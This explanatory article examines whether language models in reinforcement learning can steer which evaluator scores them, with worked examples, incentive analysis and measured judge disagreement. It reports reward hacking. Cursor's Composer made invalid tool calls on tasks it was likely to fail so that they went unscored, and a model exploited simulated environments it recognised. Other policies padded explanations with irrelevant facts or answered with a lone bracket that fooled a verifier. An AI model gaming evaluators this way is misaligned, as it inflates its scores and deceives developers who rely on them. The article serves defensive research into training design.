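# Can a Trained Model Learn to Steer Which Evaluator Judges It?

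## How a model comes to be scored by one of several evaluators

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving each of its outputs a numerical score and adjusting the program so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. Developers of large language models use it once a model has learned to continue text, to improve the model's mathematics, programming and conversation. Researchers call the model in training the policy and treat it as a rule that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over possible outputs. An evaluator is the program, person or other model that gives the score.

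Many training runs use several evaluators and a router, which is a rule or classifier that decides which evaluator scores each output. If some feature of an output makes the router more likely to choose an evaluator that scores the same work more generously, outputs with that feature will score better, and training will make them more common. Steering is a change in outputs that raises the score by changing which evaluator gives it, whether or not the model intends the change.

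### From scores to probabilities

In one common procedure, the policy writes a group of outputs for a single prompt, and the evaluator scores each one. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each output's score to get that output's advantage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the formula as r(x, yᵢ) − mean(r), where x is the prompt and yᵢ is one of the outputs. The update then pushes each output's log-probability up or down in proportion to its advantage.

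Suppose four answers to a mathematics problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. The policy becomes somewhat more likely to write answers like the first. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The Olmo developers drop such groups.

In a second procedure, direct preference optimisation, an evaluator picks the better of two outputs. The update then raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, using a reference copy of the model as the baseline.

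Neither procedure records why an output scored well. A point gained through better reasoning changes the model's parameters in the same way as one gained from a generous evaluator.

### Checkers, reward models and judges

A rule-based checker is a program that uses hand-written rules to compare an output with a known correct answer. It is strict and takes little compute. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on mathematics and found that over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. On one hard dataset, though, the checkers accepted only 78% of the correct answers. Such a checker can reject "180 minutes" when the known answer is "3 hours".

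Many tasks have no single correct answer to check against. For these, developers often use a reward model, a language model retrained to output a single number as a score. People compare pairs of responses, and the trainer fits the model so that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Reward models are fast, but style can mislead them. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites a leading reward model that picked the better response 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing, on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test built around subtle differences in content.

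A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that reads the prompt, the response and some marking instructions, then writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9% as a judge on the same hard questions. But the judge must generate all that text for every response, which takes time and money. *Agent World Model* (2026) puts the extra cost of GPT-5 as judge at about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 samples.

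Besides cost, a developer may keep several evaluators because they are good at different subjects. Wu and Lu (2025) point out in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* that the top reward model on the benchmark RewardBench 2 beats the runner-up on mathematics and safety but loses to it on factuality. Relying on a single reward model for too long may also let the policy learn that model's particular mistakes. A developer could run every reward model on every output and average the scores, but the cost grows with the number of models, and the models often disagree. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, compared the preferences of four reward models on a set of academic questions and found agreement (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) of 0.77 for one pair and only 0.43 for another. Choosing one model each time avoids both the added cost and the conflicting scores.

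An evaluator can combine two sources of evidence instead of routing outputs between them. The best-performing design in *Agent World Model* gives a judge a record of what the policy's actions changed in a database, so that the judge can check claims against facts. Because the same combined evaluator scores every output, the policy can't steer its outputs toward a different one.

When outputs go to different evaluators, the size of the disagreement matters. The leniency gap is the difference between the scores that two evaluators give to the same outputs, and it doesn't show which evaluator is right. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), one checker rejects the correct answer f(x) = 2x because the policy put it in a box, as mathematical typesetting often does. In another case, the language model o3, acting as judge, gives credit for a set of solutions that is only partly right. In *StudyBench*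 (2026), which tests models on olympiad problems, a set of rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers. A language model then reviewed the 5,981 rejections and overturned 1,753 of them (29%), which raised the overall acceptance rate from 11% to 37%. Many of the overturned answers were algebraic rearrangements that the rules had missed, so the stricter evaluator was often the mistaken one.

### How an output reaches its evaluator

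The simplest router uses only the prompt. In *Olmo 3*, each training prompt belongs to a domain, and the domain determines the evaluator before the policy responds, so the policy can't change the evaluator by answering in a different style. For mathematics, a program normalizes the answer and compares it with the reference using SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. For code, the evaluator runs a set of test cases. For prompts with checkable constraints, functions test each constraint, and the output scores 1 only if it satisfies them all. For chat, a language-model judge gives a score between 0 and 1, using a reference answer where one exists.

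Other routers take the output into account, usually to save money or to recover correct answers that an evaluator wrongly rejected. A fallback evaluator is used only when the first evaluator rejects an output or reaches no verdict. *StudyBench* has this structure, but its developers use only the rules as a training reward and keep the language model for the final evaluation. Huang and colleagues use the same kind of fallback during training. Xu and colleagues use a related method, escalation, which sends a comparison to a strong judge when a cheap reward model's uncertainty is high. They compute that uncertainty from the prompt and the two responses together.

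In the most elaborate version, *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent selects the reward function for each item. If nothing in its library fits, the agent searches the Hugging Face repository for a suitable reward model or writes a checking program, and the new tool must pass a verification step before it joins the library. The agent's formal input includes the candidate response as well as the query and the reference answer, so the response could affect the selection. In practice it may have little influence, because the selection step matches a description of the task to descriptions of the tools. Feng and colleagues report that their policy avoided padding and over-formatting its answers, but this does not show whether a response could shift the agent's choice.

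In a conversation, the policy writes part of its own later prompts. By the third turn, the prompt includes two of the policy's earlier replies, and a router that reads the conversation so far reads them too. The user's identity can also determine the evaluator. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company puts a version into service, turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated version every five hours. The evaluator is whoever is using the product. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, in which case membership of an organisation would determine whose reactions count. A single reply cannot choose its user, but over a longer exchange the policy's replies may well affect which users stay and what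 they say next.

The last kind of router leaves some outputs unscored. Composer issues tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program, and Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brings a negative reward. Going unscored is the most lenient result available for an output that would otherwise score below average. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

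### Routers that learn which reward model to use

The routers in *Olmo 3* and *StudyBench* follow fixed rules, while LASER, built by Nguyen and colleagues, learns during training which of four reward models to use. Its designers treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Each reward model corresponds to one machine.

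Training proceeds in batches of prompts, and LASER picks one reward model for the whole batch. The policy first turns each prompt into a list of numbers, an embedding, and the average of these, c, serves as a description of the batch. An algorithm called LinUCB then computes a value for each reward model k:

c·θₖ + α√(cᵀAₖ⁻¹c)

The first term uses learned weights θₖ to estimate how well model k has done on similar batches. The second term is large when LinUCB has rarely used k on such batches, as recorded in the matrix Aₖ, which makes rarely used models more likely to be chosen. The constant α sets how much LinUCB explores. LinUCB chooses the reward model with the highest value, the policy generates 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them to form pairs of better and worse responses for direct preference optimisation. LinUCB then receives the training loss with its sign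 reversed, so a low loss counts in favour of the reward model that labelled the batch.

The resulting model averaged 76.3% on three reasoning tests. The average was 74.9% when training used only the best-ranked reward model, 74.7% when it used one chosen at random for each batch, and 73.7% when it used the mean of all four scores.

LinUCB chooses a reward model using the prompts and the history of losses, not the responses, so the policy cannot directly steer the choice within a batch. The policy still has some influence because it computes the embeddings, and because the losses depend on what it writes and how easily it learns the labels. A low loss means that the policy separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones, even if the reward model preferred the wrong ones. Over many batches, LinUCB could plausibly come to favour reward models whose preferences already match the policy's.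 The paper's main comparisons cover accuracy, win rates and training time, so they don't settle whether this happens.

Wu and Lu found LASER too coarse, since prompts in one batch may suit different reward models. In their runs, LinUCB also tended to settle on one reward model after a few batches. Their alternative, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of responses. To give it prior knowledge, they ran four small reward models on 50,402 human-judged pairs before training the policy, recorded which models agreed with the human verdict, and trained a network to predict which reward model to trust on a given pair.

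During the policy's training, the router keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over a set of weights for each reward model, centred at first on what the network learned. For each new pair, it draws one set of weights from each distribution, applies them to a numerical description of the pair, and uses the reward model with the highest result. This method, called Thompson sampling, sometimes selects reward models whose weights are still uncertain, because their draws vary widely. The router then updates only the selected model's distribution, using the loss on the pair, again with its sign reversed.

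BayesianRouter scored 63.2 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, compared with 60.5 for LASER and 58.4 for random choice. The advance training helped most on familiar material. On held-out pairs from one of its training sources, the reward model the network chose was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single reward model. On an unfamiliar benchmark, the figures were 87.9% and 87.7%.

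Wu and Lu's router encodes the prompt together with both responses, although the name "per-query routing" suggests that it uses only the prompt. Including the responses is sound, because how well a reward model judges a pair depends on what the two responses say. But the policy writes those responses, so the information that makes the router more accurate also gives the policy a direct way to influence it. Steering could achieve only a limited amount, because the same reward model judges both responses and neither can get a more lenient one than the other. A response could gain only by leading the router to choose a reward model that happens to rank it first.

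### Steering, exploiting and recognising

Imagine a school where two teachers mark essays. Adams is strict and Brown is generous. An essay that gets 60 from Adams gets 75 from Brown, so the leniency gap is 15 marks. The school sends essays of more than a thousand words to Brown and the rest to Adams.

A pupil steers by padding a 900-word essay to 1,001 words, which moves it from Adams to Brown. Even if the padding makes the essay worse, so that either teacher would take three marks off, the pupil still ends up twelve marks ahead.

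A second pupil, whose long essay was going to Brown anyway, fills it with invented quotations because Brown never checks them. This pupil is exploiting an evaluator, which means using its errors to raise the score of an output it would have scored anyway. A third pupil only works out that Brown will be marking. Recognising the evaluator changes neither the teacher nor the mark, though it can be a first step towards exploiting. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it then tries tricks to get a better reward in the simulation. The model is recognising and then exploiting the evaluator, but it did nothing to put itself in the simulation.

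The two tricks also need different remedies. If Brown starts checking quotations, the second pupil's trick fails, but the first pupil's padding works as well as before. If the school picks the teacher at random, padding no longer helps, but invented quotations still work whenever Brown is picked.

A policy in the pupil's place can learn to pad its essays without planning to. Suppose it writes four equally good essays on the same title, and one happens to run past a thousand words and so goes to the more generous teacher. The marks are 60, 60, 60 and 75, with an average of 63.75. The long essay has an advantage of +11.25 and the others −3.75 each, so the update favours length. If the school assigned teachers by title instead, the same teacher would mark all four essays and every advantage would be zero.

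### What people do with assignment rules

There is little direct evidence of steering in model training, but courts and regulators have long had assignment rules that people can see and respond to. Forum shopping means filing a lawsuit in the court whose legal rules, judges or juries seem most likely to favour one's side. Judge shopping is the narrower practice of filing to get a particular judge. Pollman (2019), in *Centros@20 Series*, defines regulatory arbitrage as structuring an activity to take advantage of gaps or differences between laws or regulations.

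American federal courts show how a small detail of the assignment rule can matter. They generally assign a new case at random among the judges of a district. But the Congressional Research Service's *Where a Suit Can Proceed* (2024) explains that some districts have subdivisions with only one or two active judges, so a plaintiff who files there has a good idea of who will preside. In *Get in, Litigants*, Nair (2025) reports that Texas sued the federal government more than fifty times between January 2021 and October 2024, and filed almost two-thirds of those cases in divisions where one judge heard at least 95% of the docket. When a judge in the town of Victoria asked why the state was filing there, its lawyer answered that it was "because of our experience with you".

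Cases like this are useful because the people involved had a strong interest in the outcome and were free to look for ways to exploit the assignment rule, much as training reinforces whatever raises the score. The courts and agencies also kept records, so researchers could measure where people took their cases and what they gained.

The comparison is weaker on foresight. The Texas lawyers knew the judge's record and could read the court's published assignment orders before filing. A policy has no such plan. Training can strengthen only what the policy already produces occasionally, so a feature that would get a response sent to a favorable evaluator is not reinforced if it never appears in a sample. Once the feature appears, the same small advantage can recur over thousands of updates without anyone having planned it.

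Litigants can also choose a court without changing their argument, whereas a policy has to change the output itself. Regulatory arbitrage is closer in this respect. Minto and co-authors describe it as manipulating the form of a transaction, and cite an account in which the economic substance stays the same. The restraints differ too. Pollman observes that public anger can hurt a company that uses arbitrage, and that laws come bundled with other things a company needs, such as investors and skilled workers. A policy in training has no reputation to protect, but it does face a kind of bundling, because the change that moves an output to a more lenient evaluator may also make the output worse, as three marks' worth of padding did to the essay.

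## Testing whether an output can change its evaluator, and whether the change pays

In the school example, padding the essay raised the pupil's mark because length decided which teacher marked it and Brown marked more generously than Adams. A developer can check a scoring system for both features before training begins. A diagram is enough to show whether an output can affect which evaluator is chosen, but finding out whether the change raises the score takes some arithmetic and measurement.

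### Paths from the output to the evaluator

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a way to identify a system's incentives from a causal influence diagram. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. One node is the decision, and at least one is the utility, the quantity that training maximises. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, posts and opinions both affect clicks, and clicks are the utility. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to polarise the user to make clicks more predictable.

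An instrumental control incentive on a variable X exists when the decision changes the expected utility through its effect on X. Formally, every optimal policy must satisfy

E[U(X_d) | context] ≠ E[U | context]

where U is the utility and the context is what the policy observes before it decides. U(X_d) is the utility that would result if X took the value that a decision d gives it, while d had no other effect. In the recommender, this is the number of clicks on the usual post from a user whose opinions a different post has already changed.

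Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the utility. Even with such a chain, only some choices of numbers create the incentive, so the chain shows only that steering is possible.

In a routed scoring system, the decision is the output, X is the evaluator's identity, and the utility is the score. The direct arrow from output to score is desirable because better work should score higher. Steering requires a second path, from the output to the evaluator's identity and from there to the score.

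A policy can learn to steer which evaluator judges it only if its response can affect that choice. *Olmo 3* chooses the evaluator by the prompt's domain. A policy might well score higher if it could choose for itself, a potential gain that Everitt and colleagues call the value of control. But its response has no effect on the choice, so training has no steering to reinforce.

Their remedy for the recommender is to replace real clicks with the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, so changing the user's opinions does not increase the reward. The equivalent in routing is to choose the evaluator using only information that existed before the policy wrote anything.

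The test requires the developer to know the system's actual causal links, including accidental ones, and the diagram cannot compare the strength of two incentives. The theorems cover only a single decision, so applying them to a system that learns or converses over many steps takes more care.

### The test applied to each kind of routing

| How the system chooses the evaluator | Path within one response | Slower path |
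|---|---|---|
| By the prompt's domain | None | In a conversation, earlier replies become part of the prompt |
| By a random draw | None | None |
| One combined evaluator for everything | None | None |
| Fallback after a rejection | Output → rejection → second evaluator → score | None needed |
| Escalation when a cheap reward model is unsure | Both responses → uncertainty → judge → score | None needed |
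| BayesianRouter | Both responses → router → reward model → score | Training losses → router's weights |
| LASER | None | Training losses and the policy's embeddings → router's weights |
| Discarding outputs with invalid tool calls | Output → invalid call → no score | None needed |

Some of these paths are easy to miss. Under escalation, unusual wording can make the reward model uncertain, which sends the response to the judge even though the response never mentions it. At Cursor, the filter for invalid tool calls looked like routine data cleaning, but outputs could affect their reward by triggering it.

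The slower paths run through the router's own learning. With c again standing for the batch's embedding, and L for the normalised training loss, Nguyen and colleagues have LASER update its record for the chosen reward model k after each batch by

Aₖ ← Aₖ + ccᵀ and bₖ ← bₖ − Lc

and compute its weights as θₖ = Aₖ⁻¹bₖ. Both c and L depend on the policy.

BayesianRouter removes one of these arrows by describing each pair of responses with a separate language model of 135 million parameters instead of the policy's own embeddings, which makes it marginally slower than LASER. The arrow from the training loss remains. Wu and Lu checked the router's choices by replaying 2,939 pairs of responses that people had already judged. The reward model it selected gave the right label 88.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% when the router didn't learn during training, so learning from the loss did no harm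 on those pairs. But the responses came from a stored dataset rather than the policy in training, so the test can't show whether a policy gradually shifts the router towards reward models that favour its responses.

Ordinary training doesn't directly reinforce an output for influencing a router in this way, because the update credits each output only with its own score, not with the scores of later batches. Any drift towards reward models that give the policy higher scores would come from the router's updates, not the policy's.

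Conversations are different because one reward often covers several turns. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a verifier scores the whole sequence once, at the end, and the update applies that score to every token the model wrote. Suppose a user asks for help with a household budget, and the policy's first reply offers a spreadsheet formula. A classifier that reads the conversation may then label it as programming and send the final answer to a different evaluator. If that evaluator gives higher scores, the update also reinforces the words in the first reply that caused the switch. A developer can prevent this by choosing the evaluator from the user's opening message, but the choice will be wrong whenever the user changes the subject.

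### The expected reward under a router

Let gₖ(x, y) be the chance that the router picks evaluator k for output y to prompt x, and let rₖ(x, y) be the score that evaluator gives. The expected reward of a policy π with parameters θ is

J(θ) = E[ Σₖ gₖ(x, y) rₖ(x, y) ]

where the average runs over prompts and over the outputs the policy writes. Call the sum inside the brackets R(x, y). For a single prompt, the average is Σ π(y|x) R(x, y) over all possible outputs y. Only π depends on θ, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

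∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ].

R enters this formula as a number that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, so the trainer never has to calculate how the router would respond to a small change in the text. The router could be a neural network, a list of keywords or a person sorting outputs by hand, and training would still make outputs more common if they reached an evaluator that gave them higher scores. The trainer doesn't need to know g either. It records the score from whichever evaluator the router picked, and over many samples those scores average to R.

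If the router uses the policy's parameters, as LASER does through its embeddings, then R also depends on θ and the exact gradient has a second term, E[∇R]. Standard trainers leave that term out, which is another reason the slow path gets no direct reinforcement.

Now take two outputs, y and y′, that are equally good in the sense that each evaluator would give both the same score. With one strict and one lenient evaluator, the difference in their expected rewards is

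R(x, y′) − R(x, y) = [g_lenient(x, y′) − g_lenient(x, y)] × [r_lenient − r_strict].

The first bracket is the change in the chance of reaching the lenient evaluator, and the second is the leniency gap. If g depends on the prompt alone, the first bracket is zero for every pair of responses, and no response can gain by steering. (Breaking down the score rise of a whole training run takes a similar calculation, and is one way to detect steering.)

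Even a small gap between evaluators can have a large effect. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* gives a version of the advantage formula that subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The four essays that scored 60, 60, 60 and 75 would get advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. If Brown were more generous by one mark instead of 15, the scores would be 60, 60, 60 and 61, but the advantages would be the same. When the outputs in a group differ only in their evaluator, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. In most groups the quality of the work varies too, so a one-mark gap would make little difference.

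### A worked example with two judges

Suppose a strict judge passes 5% of wrong answers and a lenient judge passes 30%. Both pass 95% of right answers. Half of the policy's answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The router sends 20% of outputs to the lenient judge, whether or not they are right.

The chance that a wrong answer passes is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10, so the mean reward is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525. If the policy learns a style that sends every wrong answer to the lenient judge, the mean reward becomes 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.625. The mean reward rises by 0.1, but the policy still gets half of its answers right.

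Without steering, the policy would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 62% to get the same increase in mean reward. Steering also reduces the incentive to be accurate, because correcting a wrong answer adds 0.85 to the expected reward under the original routing but only 0.65 once wrong answers go to the lenient judge. If the style made answers less accurate, accuracy could fall to about 35% before the mean reward dropped below its starting level.

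Both judges pass right answers equally often, so a model gains from steering toward the lenient judge only when its answer is wrong. Averaged over all outputs, the gap between the judges' pass rates would be 0.125, half the gap for wrong answers alone. A developer who can tell right answers from wrong ones should therefore measure the two groups separately.

### How a drift penalty limits steering

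Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the model it started as. The penalty is usually a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the log of the ratio of each output's current probability to its starting probability, averaged over the policy's outputs.

The best possible policy under this penalty has a known form. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it by rewriting the training objective as the distance between the policy and a target distribution, in which each output's starting probability is multiplied by exp(R/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. The distance is zero when the policy matches the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take the ratio of two outputs' probabilities, so that the rescaling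 cancels:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)]/β

where π₀ is the starting model and π* is the best policy.

In the two-judge example, suppose a wrong answer in the steering style always goes to the lenient judge and any other wrong answer goes to the strict one. The rewards are 0.30 and 0.05 respectively, a gap of 0.25. Among wrong answers, the final odds of the steering style are the starting odds multiplied by exp(0.25/β).

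| Starting share of the style | Final share, β = 0.5 | Final share, β = 0.1 | Final share, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 75% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 13% |

A style that starts at 20% becomes the majority once β falls below about 0.18, while one that starts at 0.1% does so only once β falls below about 0.036.

Many training runs use far weaker penalties than these. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. They calculate that if two outputs start out equally likely, a reward difference of only 0.1 then makes the higher-reward one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Lambert's lecture slides on reinforcement learning show a public run on the model OLMo-2-7B with β = 0, which means no penalty. At such settings the drift penalty offers almost no protection, even against a style that starts at 0.1%.

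The table relies on a formula that describes the end point of perfect training, and a real run stops earlier. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some group-based trainers estimate the divergence in the opposite direction. The best policy then has a different form.

The shares also cover only wrong answers, which training can make scarce. If the policy initially gets a question right half the time, the best policy at β = 0.1 gets it right more than 99.9% of the time, leaving few wrong answers to steer. If the policy can't solve a question, every answer is wrong, and the shares in the table apply to all of them. Steering should therefore appear first on the hardest prompts. Cursor's Composer fits this pattern, since it learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

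### What steering requires

Steering needs a leniency gap, a path from the output to the choice of evaluator, and a style that the policy already produces at least occasionally. If there is no gap, the reward difference in the formula is zero and the style keeps its starting share. If there is no path, changing the style doesn't change the evaluator. If the style never appears in a sample, training has no high score to reinforce.

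The third condition is the least reliable protection. A style that starts at 0.1% of outputs will appear in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, but a run with 1,000 such groups will contain about eight examples, and more once training has raised the share a little. A developer who reads a few hundred outputs before training may well see none.

Experiments with a single evaluator also suggest that reachability matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which facts had determined each decision, so they knew the true quality of every explanation. One flawed verifier did not penalise irrelevant facts. The policy learned to cite more and more of them, and the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the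 verifier's score was 0.940. A second verifier used a different formula but had the same flaw, and its effect was much the same. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a verifier's leniency does damage when it applies to something the policy can do.

### How far judges differ on the same outputs

Differences in judges' overall severity usually go unnoticed because developers tend to choose judges by how well they rank outputs. If one judge scores every output in a group, its severity hardly matters, because subtracting the group average removes it. In the same experiments, Arunkumar and colleagues trained against a verifier that was missing one rule and whose scores were 0.31 too low in one run and 0.38 too low in another. The trained models reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, within the range of 0.838 to 0.905 that training against the exact verifier produced.

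A router that depends on the output removes this protection. Two outputs in the same group can now go to judges with different standards, so a previously harmless difference in scoring level may rank the worse output higher.

Educational testing has a standard way to separate a marker's severity from the quality of the work. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and language models rating summaries. The method, many-facet Rasch measurement, models the odds that a rater gives one category rather than the category just below:

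log[P(c + 1)/P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the summary's quality, ρ the rater's severity, δ the difficulty of the aspect being rated, and τ the difficulty of that step on the scale. Because every rater marks the same summaries, the model can estimate ρ separately from θ.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used the same method on 12 language models that each marked 977 Portuguese practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. All 12 models' correlations with the human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who compared only correlations would have thought the models were nearly interchangeable. On the Rasch scale the spread was 2.72, so an essay's odds of getting the next higher category were about 15 times as high with the most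 lenient model as with the most severe.

On four sets of English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient of 11 models was 15% to 33% of the scale. The two trained people who had marked each set differed by about 1%. Comparing the range of 11 judges with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's. When he reworded the marking instructions, the models' order of severity on the English essays changed considerably, so a developer can't simply look up a judge's severity in someone else's results.

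Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, found a similar pattern in a test of whether models follow written rules. They stored the models' answers and had judges from three companies score them. One model's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by 0.216 depending on the judge. Yet the judges ranked the models in the same order, except for two that were 0.02 apart. Because the answers were stored, adding a judge required no new output from the tested models. A developer can measure a leniency gap the same way before training.

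On a scale from 0 to 1, the most and least generous judges in a panel differed by 0.22 on the Portuguese essays, 0.15 to 0.33 on the four English sets and up to 0.22 on the compliance scores, so the gap of 0.25 in the worked example is within the measured range. A typical pair of judges would be closer. In the Portuguese essays, the standard deviation of severity was 64 points out of 1,000, or 0.064. At β = 0.1, a gap of that size would raise the frequency of a steering style from 20% to about 32%.

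Subtracting each judge's average offset narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With 100 human-marked essays as a reference, Sunkavalli reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Much of the remaining error came from judges disagreeing about particular essays. On two of the English sets, the judges were also relatively more generous to weak essays than to strong ones. A policy could still gain by steering those kinds of output, even if the judges' averages matched.

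The gap can also change during a run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same essays an average mark 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so upgrading one of two hosted judges could create a gap that wasn't there at the start. Re-marking the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect a shift of that size.

Training can widen the gap between two evaluators' judgments. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports runs on medical questions in which a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, checked answers against a list of criteria and a panel of stronger judges checked GPT-4o-mini's decisions. The panel rejected about 39% of the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit early in training, and about 64% by the end. A gap measured on the starting model's outputs may therefore be smaller than the gap later in training.

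### Accepting what either evaluator passes, or only what both pass

If a second evaluator judges every output the first rejects, an output passes when either one accepts it. Suppose the first evaluator passes 1% of wrong answers, the second passes 20%, and their mistakes are independent. Both reject a wrong answer with probability 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792, so about 21% of wrong answers pass, almost the same as the 20% that would pass if the second evaluator judged alone.

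Here an answer needs no special style to reach the second evaluator, because the first evaluator's rejection sends it there. In the earlier example, a fallback from the strict judge to the lenient one would pass 33.5% of wrong answers, more than the lenient judge passes alone. The mean reward would be 0.666 before the policy had learned anything.

If both evaluators must pass an answer, the share of wrong answers that get through falls to 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2%. The system can save money by sending only the first evaluator's acceptances to the second. The output still affects whether the second evaluator judges it, so the diagram contains a path. But reaching the second evaluator can only turn a pass into a fail.

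A double requirement rejects more correct answers than a fallback does. If each evaluator independently passes 95% of correct answers, a fallback passes 99.75% of them and a double requirement only 90.25%. The difference is much larger with an unreliable checker. Huang and colleagues found rule-based checkers that accepted only 78% of correct answers on one hard dataset. If such a checker were paired with an independent judge that passes 95%, a fallback would pass about 99% of correct answers and a double requirement about 74%.

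Language models' errors tend not to be independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify the relationship between pairs of sentences, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. This makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, by the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

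*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder version of the same problem, in which ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so a second copy of the same judge is a weak check on the first.

Shared mistakes barely affect the fallback but can undo much of the benefit of requiring both evaluators to pass an answer. If the 20% evaluator passes every wrong answer that the 1% evaluator passes, the fallback accepts 20% of wrong answers, compared with 21% if their mistakes were independent. The double requirement accepts 1% instead of 0.2%, which is no better than the 1% evaluator alone.

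The choice also depends on whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm in training. Arunkumar and colleagues found that, for the same amount of ranking error reaching the policy, verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. A second set of runs gave a ratio of 3.2, though with an uncertainty interval from 1.0 to 10.5. They also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and co-authors on school mathematics problems in which false rejections did more harm. The errors in that experiment were random, so no particular kind of wrong answer passed reliably. The case for requiring a second pass is stronger when a judge is consistently lenient towards one kind of wrong answer, because training can then reinforce that kind of answer.

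## What training runs have shown so far

Huang and colleagues saw training reinforce wrong answers of this kind when they used a fallback that reliably passed them.

### A fallback that accepted a bracket

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and the task was mathematics. A rule-based checker marked each answer first, and a small language model, the verifier, judged the answers it rejected. The policy trained with an off-the-shelf verifier of 1.5 billion parameters averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for the policy trained with the checker alone.

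Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the verifier on about 20,000 verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's, and changed its instructions to include the question. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision (the share of its acceptances that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73. But the fine-tuned verifier was also easier to fool. After about 450 iterations, the training reward diverged upward from GPT-4o's scores for samples of the policy's answers, and those scores later fell steeply.

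The policy had begun to answer with single symbols or long strings of gibberish. In one case, the correct answer was 0.3, but the policy wrote only an opening curly bracket. In its reasoning, the verifier treated the bracket as the set containing 0.3 and that set as equivalent to the number, so it marked the answer correct.

Training reward also diverged on a second mathematics dataset, after about 400 steps, and on general science questions, after about 200. The policy from the science run scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 36.4% before any training and 41.4% after training with the rules alone.

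These runs show models exploiting the verifier. The verifier judged every answer that the rules rejected, including both honest mistakes and brackets. Replacing a mistake with a bracket therefore raised the score only because the verifier misjudged the bracket. Replacing a correct answer with a bracket could move the judgment from the rules to the verifier, but this could not raise the score of an answer that passed the rules, because it already had full marks.

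The fallback was still essential, since the rules alone give no reward for a bracket. But adding it introduced both an easily fooled evaluator and a way to reach it, because wrong answers went there automatically. The study therefore can't separate steering from exploitation, or show whether the policy would have learned to reach the verifier if that had required a change of style.

### Exploitation with a single judge

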